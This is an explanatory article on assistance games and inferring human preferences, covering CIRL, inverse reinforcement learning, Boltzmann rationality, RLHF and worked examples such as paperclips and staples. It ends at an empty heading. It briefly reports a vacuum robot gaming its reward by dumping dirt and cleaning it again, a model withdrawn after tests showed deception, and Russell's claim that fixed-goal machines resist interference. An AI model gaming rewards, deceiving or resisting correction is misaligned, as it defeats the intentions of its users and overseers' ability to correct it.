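# Assistance games and the inference of human preferences from imperfect feedback

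## Why a machine would have to learn what people want

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person. Both work for the same reward, but at the start only the person knows what earns it, so the machine has to infer this from what the person does and says. The model comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. It is an alternative to the usual approach, in which a designer writes down an objective and the machine pursues it.

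### The trouble with written objectives

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also retold W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener thought speed made the problem worse, because a fast machine may finish its work before people have the information they need to step in. He warned that people who start such a machine must first make certain that its goal is what they really want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

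*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced assistance games, gives two more examples. In the first, King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and disaster follows. In the second, taken from a standard AI textbook, a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. A designer who notices this can reward a clean floor instead, but the robot might then keep children out of the room. Such fixes can work when a machine can do only a few things, but the more it can do, the more ways there are to score well that the designer never thought of.

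### Decisions, rewards and beliefs

Suppose a household robot, the assistant, makes a morning drink for a woman called Ana. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as whether the kettle is full, what is in the cupboard and whether Ana is up. An *action* is something the assistant can do, such as brewing coffee, brewing tea, asking a question or waiting. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step. In this example, making Ana's preferred drink earns a reward of 1, making the other drink earns 0, and interrupting her with a question subtracts 0.1.

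A *Markov decision process* puts these pieces together. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, whatever happened earlier. To solve the process is to find the policy with the highest expected total of

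r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a good cup of coffee two steps from now is worth 0.81 of one now. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that find good policies by experience: the machine tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts.

All this assumes that the assistant can see the whole state. If it cannot, the problem is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, usually shortened to POMDP. In Ana's kitchen the hidden part is her taste. Write it as θ, the *reward parameter*: the unknown quantity, here either "coffee" or "tea", that fixes what she wants. The assistant then holds a *belief*, a probability for each possible θ, and revises it by Bayes' rule whenever Ana does something:

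new probability of θ ∝ (probability of her action if θ is true) × (old probability of θ)

The first factor on the right is the *human model*, an assumption about how a person with a given θ behaves. Suppose that Ana, half asleep, reaches for the tin of her preferred drink on 73% of mornings and for the other tin on the rest. If an assistant starts at even odds and sees her reach for the coffee, it should put the probability that she prefers coffee at 73%. A second such morning raises the probability to 88%, and a third to 95%. If she then reaches for the tea, it falls back to 88%.

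*Regret* measures the effect of this ignorance as the reward lost compared with the best policy for the true reward. If the assistant is 73% sure that Ana wants coffee, brewing it without asking has an expected regret of 0.27. Asking first has a regret of 0.1 if Ana answers truthfully, so the assistant should ask. At 88%, asking is still slightly better, with a regret of 0.10 against 0.12. At 95%, the assistant should brew the coffee without asking. Because the assistant can decide by comparing expected regrets, the designer doesn't have to add a rule about when to ask. These figures cover a single morning, and an answer that also helps on later mornings is worth more.

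### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that does well under a given reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and worked out which reward functions would make a given policy optimal. There are usually many. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Later methods choose among the candidates with a tie-breaking rule or assign each a prior probability.

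Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) seems to avoid the need for a written objective, because the machine watches people, infers what they want and acts on that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in this approach. One is that the machine would adopt the person's wants as its own. Ana's behaviour in the morning shows that she wants coffee, but a robot that copied this desire would want coffee for itself, which wouldn't help her. This is easy to correct by keeping the assistant's objective fixed at getting reward for Ana and letting its observations change only its estimate of what that reward is.

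IRL's other, more fundamental flaw is that it assumes the person is doing the task efficiently, as she would if nobody were watching. An expert working efficiently often teaches a learner little. The assistant can watch Ana make a cup of coffee smoothly and learn nothing about where she keeps the spare coffee or what to do when someone leaves the pot on the hot plate. She would teach more by explaining the steps and showing it the cupboard where the spare coffee is. The assistant might also ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make a few bad cups under her guidance. Standard IRL doesn't allow for any of this, because it treats the person as acting alone and the machine as an observer.

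### What a fallible choice reveals

Assuming that people behave optimally creates another problem. Stuart Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) gives the example of a lost game of chess. The loser made a mistake at some point, but a machine that takes people to be perfectly rational might well conclude that the loser wanted to lose. Any usable model of human behaviour therefore has to allow for mistakes.

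The most common way to do so is *Boltzmann rationality*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find in IRL work from 2007 and 2008. A person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | θ) = exp(β·Q(a, θ)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a′, θ))

Here Q(a, θ) is the value of option a to someone whose reward parameter is θ, and the sum runs over all the options a′. The *rationality coefficient* β sets how closely the person's choices follow value. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit, mistakes disappear. If coffee is worth 1 to Ana, tea 0 and cold milk −1, then at β = 1 she takes coffee 67% of the time, tea 24% and milk 9%. Much of the formula's appeal is that it makes large mistakes rarer than small ones.

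With only two options, A and B, it shrinks to the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r_A − r_B)))

The log odds of choosing A are then β times its reward advantage. These are the resulting chances of choosing the better option:

| Reward gap | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 73% | 92% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

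Ana's 73% is the entry for a gap of 1 at β = 1. At β = 2, she would reach for the right tin 88% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the product of β and the gap, so choices between two options cannot show whether Ana is careful with a mild preference or careless with a strong one. Log odds add under Bayes' rule, so two mornings of evidence at β = 1 moved the assistant's belief exactly as far as one morning at β = 2 would have.

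Researchers use the formula more because it is convenient than because evidence shows that people behave this way. According to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most IRL algorithms use one of three very simple models of behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality, and these models will be wrong in most situations.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

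The Bradley–Terry model also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models. In outline, RLHF has three steps.

1. The developers have the model write two answers to the same request, and a *rater*, a person who supplies judgements for training, marks the better one. They collect a large number of such comparisons.
2. They fit a *reward model*, a neural network that gives any answer a score. The fitting makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. With β set to 1, a network that scores the preferred answer one point above the rejected one gave that choice a probability of 73%, for a penalty of −ln 0.73, or 0.31. A network with the two scores the wrong way round incurs a penalty of 1.31, and training corrects it harder.
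3. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well, usually with a charge for drifting far from the model it started as.

Like IRL, RLHF spares the designer from writing an objective by hand. But after the second step, the reward model is a fixed objective like any other. In the third step, the language model maintains no estimate of what the raters might have meant and has no built-in reason to ask them. Developers can collect new comparisons and repeat the process, but each round trains the system against a single set of scores.

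### Russell's proposal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote both the 2000 paper on IRL and the 2016 paper on assistance games, thinks it is a mistake to give a machine a fixed objective. He uses the term "standard model" for the prevailing approach, in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This approach suits chess and route-finding, where people can state the goal in full. Russell argues that in other settings people are very unlikely to specify what they want completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a fixed goal will try to stop anyone from interfering with it.

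Russell's replacement has three principles, which he put forward in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and restated in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible. The machine is uncertain at first what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, in which Russell includes choices, commands, requests, inaction, artefacts and social structures.

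Uncertainty about a goal changes what a machine should do if the machine can learn more about the goal. Russell accepts that a machine that can never learn more can average over the possible goals and pursue the average. For example, if a person is equally likely to want coffee or tea, each drink is worth 0.5 on average, and an assistant that cannot find out which they want may brew either. If the assistant can ask, brewing immediately is still worth 0.5, but asking first and then brewing the right drink is worth 0.9. An assistant built only to pursue the average reward would have no reason to ask.

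Another objection concerns whose values the machine should have. A version of the principles published by Scientific American referred to human "values", a word Russell came to avoid. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Nathan Gardels prints Russell's answer to the charge that alignment presupposes one universal idea of the good life. Russell says he knows nobody working on alignment who believes in installing a single set of values. He talks instead about preferences in the economist's sense, which cover everything "from pizza to paradise", and he imagines machines learning a separate predictive model for each person, billions of them if necessary. This answers the complaint about uniformity but leaves open how a machine should trade one person's preferences against another's, which Russell lists among the unsolved problems.

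In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed deception and other misalignment. "I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. In a Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell recalled first using the term "alignment" in 2014 and said he now regrets it. He said people have come to think that the only solution is a machine that matches them perfectly and knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejected the idea that engineers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

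This is close to what he argued in the 2019 book, though the headline makes it sound like a retreat. The second principle already assumes a machine that does not know exactly what people want, and the case for assistance games is that such a machine can still be useful if it knows that it does not know. A harder doubt is that the proposal may only move the written objective instead of removing it. The designer no longer specifies what Ana wants, but someone must still specify what she might want, how likely each possibility is at the outset, and how her wants show in her behaviour. A mistake in any of these can mislead the assistant much as a badly written reward would.

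### From hidden goals to a shared game

The idea of an assistant that works out what its user wants is older than the 2016 paper. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) gave it a general form, the *hidden-goal Markov decision process*. At the start of each episode, a person picks a goal from a finite list, such as the dishes she might cook or the computer folders she might open. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant may always choose to do nothing. It tries to maximize the expected total reward, measured from the person's point of view. This is a POMDP in which the goal is the only hidden part of the state and stays fixed throughout the episode.

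The problem is hard even though so little is hidden. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistance is PSPACE-complete, among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even when every action has a certain outcome. Their proof relies on odd cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. They therefore turned to an easier version in which the person is competent without help, the assistant's actions never do harm, and the person gets a bonus of 1 whenever the assistant has prepared the step she was about to take. In this version, a simple policy that looks only at the next step does well. Its expected regret, measured against an assistant that knows the goal, is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of how uncertain the goal is at the outset. Eight equally likely dishes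 have an entropy of three bits, so the assistant misses at most three bonuses on average, however long the recipe.

They also built working assistants. An assistant rarely knows its user's habits in advance, so theirs began by assuming that people are close to rational and then updated that assumption. The assistants substantially reduced users' effort in two game-like environments with human subjects and in a tool that offered shortcuts to the folder a computer user was looking for.

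In the hidden-goal model, the person's policy is part of the environment and is given in advance. It may not be a good policy, and the person does not choose it to help the assistant learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player. Their θ can stand for any reward function, including a hidden goal, and the two players look for the pair of policies that together earn the most reward. Ana now has a reason to spend a minute showing the assistant where she keeps the spare coffee, because any reward the assistant earns by knowing is also hers.

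## The assistance game: definition and solution

An assistance game has eight parts and a rule for which parts each player can see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and many papers still use the abbreviation. The example of Ana's kitchen illustrates each part.

| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | What is in the cupboard, whether the kettle is full |
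| A_H | The human's actions | Reach for a tin, answer a question, wait |
| A_A | The assistant's actions | Brew coffee, brew tea, ask, wait |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | How likely the kettle is to boil once it is on |
| Θ | The possible values of θ | Coffee, tea |
| R | The reward for a step, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | 1 for the preferred drink, 0 for the other, −0.1 for a question |
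| P₀ | The prior probability of each starting state and each θ | Even odds of coffee and tea |
| γ | The discount factor | 0.9 |

A random draw from P₀ determines the first state and θ. Only Ana observes θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, earn the same reward and see what the other did. The world then moves to a new state with the probabilities in T, while θ stays the same. Both players know everything else in the table, so the assistant knows the formula for the reward but not the value of θ in it.

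The assistant shares the reward but never observes it, so its policy can depend only on past states and actions. If it could observe the reward after each cup, it would learn what Ana likes from a single cup of coffee.

The value of a pair of policies, one for each player, is the discounted total of the shared reward, averaged over the prior and all later chance events. Teaching and asking bring no reward of their own, so a solution includes them only when they raise this value.

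### Optimal pairs and best responses

The *optimal pair* is the pair of policies with the highest value. It is the best the two players could do if they agreed on a complete plan before Ana observed θ. A *best response* is the best policy for one player when the other's policy is fixed. Once Ana's policy is fixed, she is part of the assistant's environment, as in the hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues, and the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP.

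Standard IRL is a best response of this kind. If a human demonstrates a task as she would do it alone, the assistant can do no better than to infer θ by IRL and act on the result. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in some games the human's best response to such an assistant is to demonstrate differently. In those games, the assistant's policy is a best response to her original policy, but the two policies together are not optimal.

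Two policies can be best responses to each other without being the best possible pair. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, proves this with a game in which a human first guides a robot through terrain without lava. Later the robot must choose alone between a region with lava and one without. The human is equally likely to value lava or to dislike it by the same amount, and several of the routes she can demonstrate are equally good. If she picks among them at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess. If the robot ignores which of them she picks, she has no reason to favor one. Neither can gain by changing policy alone, but both would gain if one route meant "go to the lava" and another meant "avoid it".

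Such a code doesn't reduce the reward, but swapping its two meanings would work equally well, so there are two optimal pairs. If the human follows one while the robot follows the other, the robot goes to the wrong region every time. Computing an optimal pair therefore doesn't settle how to build an assistant, because the designer can program only the robot.

### Why the belief is enough

In principle, either policy could depend on everything that has happened so far, which would leave an enormous number of policies to search. Problems in which several actors share a reward but hold different information are called *decentralised* POMDPs. They are hard because each actor has to consider what the others have seen, what the others believe it has seen, and so on. They are NEXP-complete, and the general algorithms take doubly exponential time.

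Assistance games avoid the worst of this because θ is the only private information. The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees the states and both players' actions but not θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the assistant what to do and gives Ana a *decision rule*, such as "reach for the tin if you prefer coffee, wait if you prefer tea". Ana then applies the rule to her own preference. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies this way, and the two players can reproduce any coordinator because they have both seen what it has seen and can work out its instructions themselves. The best coordinator therefore earns exactly as much reward as the best pair of policies, and finding that coordinator is a problem with a single decision-maker. The hidden state consists of the world state and θ, so there are only |S| × |Θ| possibilities.

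An optimal policy for a single-agent POMDP needs only the current belief, and the coordinator's belief about θ is the same as the assistant's. So there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, and Ana's depends on those and θ itself. If the assistant has seen Ana reach for the coffee, then the tea, then the coffee again, and its belief is back at 73%, it can forget the order. Ana has seen everything the assistant has, so she can calculate its belief too and tell when more teaching would be worthwhile.

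The reduction is exponential. In a general decentralised problem, the coordinator must also keep track of everything each actor might have observed in private. If Ana received one private yes-or-no signal a minute, there would be 1,024 possible histories after ten minutes and over a million after twenty. If her only secret is which of two tastes she has, the number of possibilities stays at two. *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, a researcher's account of an early project, describes a case where the hidden variable was the human's own belief, built up from everything she had observed. This belief had many more dimensions than a typical θ, and finding the robot's optimal policy was the first serious obstacle.

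However, the reduction gives the coordinator many more actions to choose from. It must pick both an assistant action and a decision rule for the human, which gives |A_A| × |A_H|^|Θ| options. In a cooking game where each player can prepare one of three ingredients or do nothing, the coordinator has 4 × 4² = 64 options at each step if there are two possible recipes, and over four million if there are ten.

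Hadfield-Menell avoids this extra computation by exploiting the human's knowledge of everything relevant. For any plan the assistant might follow, a human who knows θ can work out her own best action, so the algorithm can keep that action and discard every other decision rule. This reduces the coordinator's options to four again, and the solution is still optimal. In a test with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard exact method took 395 seconds and the modified one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes the standard method ran out of memory, while the modified one solved a game with six in about a third of a second. POMDPs are still hard, and exact methods soon become impractical as games grow. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains assistants on much larger games.

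### Paperclips and staples

One game from the 2016 paper is small enough to solve by hand. A human and an assistant make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and every value is equally likely at the start. The human moves first and makes two items: two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The assistant sees what she made and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. The game then ends, and both players receive the value of everything they made.

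The assistant moves last and will learn nothing more, so it should act on its mean estimate of θ. Ninety staples are worth 90(1 − θ), ninety paperclips are worth 90θ, and fifty of each are worth 50 whatever θ is. Making fifty of each is best when the mean estimate lies between 4/9 and 5/9. Otherwise, the assistant should make 90 of the item that seems more valuable.

Suppose first that the human acts as an expert working alone would. She makes two staples when θ is below 0.5, two paperclips when it is above 0.5, and one of each only when it is exactly 0.5. An assistant that sees two staples infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. It therefore makes 90 more staples, and the total is worth 92(1 − θ). Likewise, the two make 92 paperclips when θ is above 0.5. The larger of θ and 1 − θ averages 0.75, so the expected value is 92 × 0.75 = 69.0.

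This does badly when the human is almost indifferent. At θ = 0.49, her two staples are worth 1.02 and the assistant's ninety are worth 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If she made one of each instead, her own move would earn 1.00, but the assistant would take θ to be 0.5 and make fifty of each, bringing the total to 51. She would lose 0.02 on her own move and gain 4.10 from the assistant's.

She should therefore make one of each whenever 51 is more than she would get from 92 of her preferred item. If she prefers staples, the break-even point is where

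92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

and if she prefers paperclips it is where 92θ = 51, so θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Between these thresholds she makes one of each, and outside them she makes two of the item she prefers. The assistant has no reason to change its replies. Two staples now imply a mean θ of about 0.22, which still calls for ninety staples, and one of each implies a mean of 0.5, which calls for the mixed batch. The expected total is

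2 × ∫₀^(41/92) 92(1 − θ) dθ + 51 × (10/92) = 63.73 + 5.54 ≈ 69.3

The first term covers the two outer ranges and the second covers the middle one. The gain over expert demonstration is only 0.27, or 0.4%. The human acts differently for 11% of possible values of θ, and the gain in those cases averages 2.5. Little further gain is possible, since even an assistant that knew θ from the start would raise the total only to 69.28. The game shows that expert demonstration can be suboptimal, but we can't infer from it how large the loss usually is.

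A best response by the assistant is not enough, because the result also depends on the human's policy. If she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 1/3 and 2/3, the assistant's best response is the same as before, but the expected total falls to 68.1, which is worse than with no teaching. The total falls because she now asks for a mixed batch in many cases where ninety of one item would have been worth more.

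A backwards code does slightly better than that. The human makes two paperclips to ask for staples and two staples to ask for paperclips, and the assistant interprets her choice that way. With the thresholds adjusted, these policies are best responses to each other and give an expected total of 68.3. They lose only some of the value of the two items she makes. But if she uses the ordinary code and the assistant reads it backwards, the expected total drops to about 25.

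### Demonstrating a route

The 2016 paper also tested teaching on a grid where a robot moved one square at a time. The reward came from 3 or 10 features, each a patch of value centred on a point that both players knew. The features' weights, θ, were drawn at random between −1 and 1. For the first half of the game, a simulated human steered the robot while it observed. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. It inferred the reward with maximum-entropy IRL, a method that assumes the demonstrator is a slightly noisy expert.

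An expert demonstrator heads for the most valuable spot and stays there, so in one example the robot learned where that spot was and little else. An instructive demonstrator visited a second valuable area as well. The program chose her path by maximizing

(reward along the path) − η × (mismatch)²

The mismatch is the difference between how much of each feature the path collects and how much the robot would expect from someone with the true θ. The constant η sets how much reward the demonstrator will sacrifice to make θ clear.

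Both kinds of demonstration faced the same 500 randomly drawn rewards. The averages are in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, and lower is better.

| Measure | Features | Expert | Instructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 3 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Regret | 10 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Distance between inferred and true rewards | 3 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| Distance between inferred and true rewards | 10 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instruction removed almost all the regret with three features and about three quarters of it with ten. In the ten-feature case, this happened even though the robot's estimate of the reward was hardly more accurate overall. The robot had apparently learned the parts of the reward that affected where it should go but stayed wrong about much of the rest. That is usually a good tradeoff for an assistant, though errors that are harmless on one map could matter on another.

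A follow-up varied β, the level of rationality the robot expected from the demonstrator. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfection, the human can't use her choice of route to distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best path.

These results are better evidence of what teaching could achieve than of what people do. The demonstrator was a program that knew how the robot learned, whereas Ana would have to guess. The robot also assumed that its teacher was an expert just doing the task. An assistant that expected to be taught could draw stronger conclusions, and the human could then adjust her teaching accordingly.

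### Learning the reward first and acting later

An obvious alternative is to have one module infer what the person wants and another act on the answer. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, calls this two-stage design reward learning and compares it with an assistance game. Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL in 2022.

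In his main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so an assistant can make it, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants and finish the pie. A two-stage system cannot form this plan, because asking belongs to the first stage and baking to the second. If it asks first, it won't have started the crust when Alice gets home. If it bakes first, it has to guess the filling, with a one-in-three chance of being right.

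Under the pie plan, the robot can start before it knows Alice's goal, because making the crust is useful whichever pie she wants. Waiting to choose the filling is worthwhile because the robot predicts that Alice will later tell it which one she wants.

Assistance also changes which questions a robot should ask. A household robot designed only to improve its estimate of θ might ask Alice when she likes to have dinner, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would like to hide if aliens came from Mars, because all three answers provide information about her preferences. An assistant chooses questions based on how it expects to use the answers, so it asks about dinner but doesn't ask about aliens unless there is evidence that they are coming.

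The third benefit Shah describes is that an assistant can learn from a person's actions without asking questions. If Alice starts collecting the ingredients for a pie, the assistant can infer what she is doing and fetch the mixing bowl. A two-stage learner could watch her bake one pie from start to finish and then help with the next one.

According to Shah, a two-stage system is formally equivalent to an assistance game restricted so that the human communicates in a first phase and the assistant acts without further feedback in a second. An optimal assistant in the unrestricted game can always copy the two-phase plan, so it never does worse on average. How much better it does depends on the task. If Alice can answer every relevant question before the robot starts work, the two designs perform equally well. A designer could also narrow the gap by repeating the two stages every hour, but questions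 would then follow the designer's schedule rather than an estimate of when they would help.

The comparison concerns how a finished system behaves, not how developers train it. Shah points out that training on human feedback could produce a system that behaves like either design. For example, a language model trained with RLHF may well learn to ask a clarifying question if raters reward it for doing so. The argument therefore does not prove that RLHF produces poor assistants.

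The paper also assumes a great deal about the assistant. As Shah says, it sets out the mathematics and discusses agents that are optimal for it, without explaining how to build them. The assistant needs a model of the human, and a fair idea of how the world works and what Alice is likely to want. The comparison also ignores the computation that planning requires, although one plan that covers both learning and acting is much harder to compute than two separate ones. An assistant that only approximates the optimal plan could do worse than a simpler system that handles learning and acting separately and does each well.

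### Learning to work together over many rounds

Both the 2016 game and Shah's comparison concern what ideal players would do. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) studies how well two players can learn to cooperate when they start without a common code and have limited computing time. In this version, the human and the assistant play T short rounds. In each round, the human sees a preference θ, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees her action and replies with its own, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike in the original game, the assistant sees this reward, but not what any other reply would have earned.

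The yardstick is the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. A human policy assigns an action to each preference, and an assistant policy assigns a reply to each human action. For a share α between 0 and 1, the researchers define

α-assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward earned)

They give algorithms for both players that run in a reasonable time. When α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, this regret divided by the number of rounds shrinks towards zero. If the best pair would earn 0.80 a round on average, the players are guaranteed about 0.51 a round in the long run, even in the worst possible game. In many games they would earn more.

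The first difficulty is the number of policy pairs. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching through them by treating the assistant's policy as a dictionary with one reply for each human action. Given a dictionary, the human's best policy is easy to find, because she picks the entry that best suits her current preference. The remaining problem is choosing a good dictionary. Adding an entry never hurts, but it helps less when the dictionary already serves most preferences. Mathematicians call this property of diminishing returns *submodularity*, and good approximate methods exist for problems that have it.

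The method first solves a relaxed problem in which the dictionary may contain fractions of entries, then treats the fractions as probabilities and draws a real dictionary at random. The 63% comes from the random draw. Suppose k entries, each for a different human action, would each suit a certain preference, and the draw includes each with probability 1/k. The chance that it includes none of them is (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is 25% for two entries and 30% for three, and approaches 1/e, about 37%, as k grows. The draw therefore keeps at least 63% of the relaxed solution's value on average, and the relaxed solution is worth at least as much as the best real dictionary.

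The players must also arrive at the same dictionary without a coordinator. The human runs the method privately and plays her half of the pair it recommends, while the assistant learns by trial and error which reply to each of her actions earns the highest reward. This works if the human seldom changes her policy and the assistant adapts quickly to each change. The total shortfall over T rounds then grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the players agree on a codebook beforehand, the human can announce a new policy through a string of actions, and the shortfall grows only as √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without the codebook and 0.01 with it.

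The result also rules out any efficient algorithm that guarantees a larger share than 1 − 1/e, unless RP = NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve quickly, with errors in one direction only. If the two were equal, thousands of problems that have had no known fast algorithm for decades would have fast randomised ones, which few computer scientists expect.

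The source of the difficulty is easiest to see when the human's actions serve only as signals. Suppose she has five signals and the assistant has a thousand possible replies, each of which satisfies some preferences and not others. The best dictionary maps the signals to the five replies that together satisfy the most preferences. Finding those replies is the *maximum coverage* problem, which is NP-hard to approximate within a factor better than 1 − 1/e. An efficient learner with a better guarantee could beat that factor by playing against a simulated human.

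This limit applies to algorithms that must handle every game, so it doesn't rule out solving the paperclips game exactly. It is also consistent with the reduction to a single decision-maker, which removes the need to reason about private histories but leaves a hard problem. The positive result requires that the sequence of preferences not depend on how play has gone, and its guarantee doesn't cover long interactions under one lasting preference, as in Ana's kitchen. The assistant needs only its own list of actions and the rewards it sees, but the human has to know the reward function, run an optimization method after every round and act on its output.

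## How human and assistant interpret each other's actions

A person may act differently when she is showing an assistant what she wants than when she is just getting a job done. The assistant sees only her actions, so it has to assume which of the two she is doing. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a human *literal* if she acts as she would alone, and *pedagogic* if she also chooses her actions for what an assistant that takes her to be literal will learn from them. A *literal assistant* assumes the human is literal, and a *pragmatic assistant* assumes she is pedagogic. The word "pragmatic" comes from linguistics, where it describes how listeners use context to work out what a speaker means.

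In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on grass. It watches a person choose between two equally quick routes, one on pavement and one on grass. A literal human who doesn't mind people walking on the grass picks a route at random, while a pedagogic one takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Anyone who does mind keeps to the pavement. If the robot starts at even odds and sees her take the pavement, what it should conclude depends on which kind of human it assumes she is. A literal robot, which assumes she is literal, should put the probability that grass is off limits at 1/(1 + ½), or 67%. A pragmatic robot, which assumes she is pedagogic, should be certain, because a pedagogic human who allowed grass would have walked on it. If she is actually literal, the pragmatic robot may become certain because of a choice she made at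 random. A literal robot watching a pedagogic human stays unsure, even though she meant her choice to remove that doubt.

### Teaching and expecting to be taught

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, looked for a pair of policies in which each player's assumption about the other is true. Their human is Boltzmann-rational, but the values she compares include the help she will get later:

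P(a | θ, b) ∝ exp(β·Q(a, b, θ))

Here b is the assistant's current belief, and Q is the total reward the pair can expect if she takes action a and the assistant updates its belief in response. The assistant uses the same formula as its model of the human. This is circular, since Q depends on how the assistant updates and the update depends on Q. A *pragmatic–pedagogic equilibrium* is a solution in which Q and the update are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues compute it by working backwards from the last step of the game.

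The method was tested in a simulated kitchen where the human wants one of four dishes but cannot tell the assistant which. The figures are the share of games in which the two cooked the dish the human wanted.

| Human's β | Literal human and assistant | Equilibrium pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

A similar game shows where the gain comes from. In the game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), the human wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread and one of meat) or a soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato). A literal human who wants soup may start with any of the three ingredients, so the assistant learns little from seeing her take bread. In the optimal pair, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and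 does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste time if she were cooking alone, but here the assistant can infer from it that she doesn't want soup, because she would have started with tomatoes if she did.

A game can have several such equilibria, including backwards codes like the one for paperclips and staples. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the most natural code, but this doesn't follow from their equations.

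### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, start from a human acting alone and build upwards, which does select a code. Their assistant reasons through four levels:

- **H0** is a human who pursues her goal as if nobody were helping.
- **R1** is an assistant that takes her actions at face value. It assumes it is watching H0.
- **H2** is a human who anticipates how R1 will interpret each action and respond to it.
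- **R3** is an assistant that assumes it is watching H2.

H0 and R1 are the literal human and the literal assistant, H2 is the pedagogic human, and R3 is the pragmatic assistant. When the assistant is R3, H0, R1 and H2 are only steps in its calculation.

In their example, a human and an assistant play a game where they build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The human adds the third and the assistant adds the fourth. The human wants either an L, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, or a wide shape, which needs both at the side. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

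| Human's block, then assistant's | Reward if she wants the wide shape | Reward if she wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

### The inference ceiling

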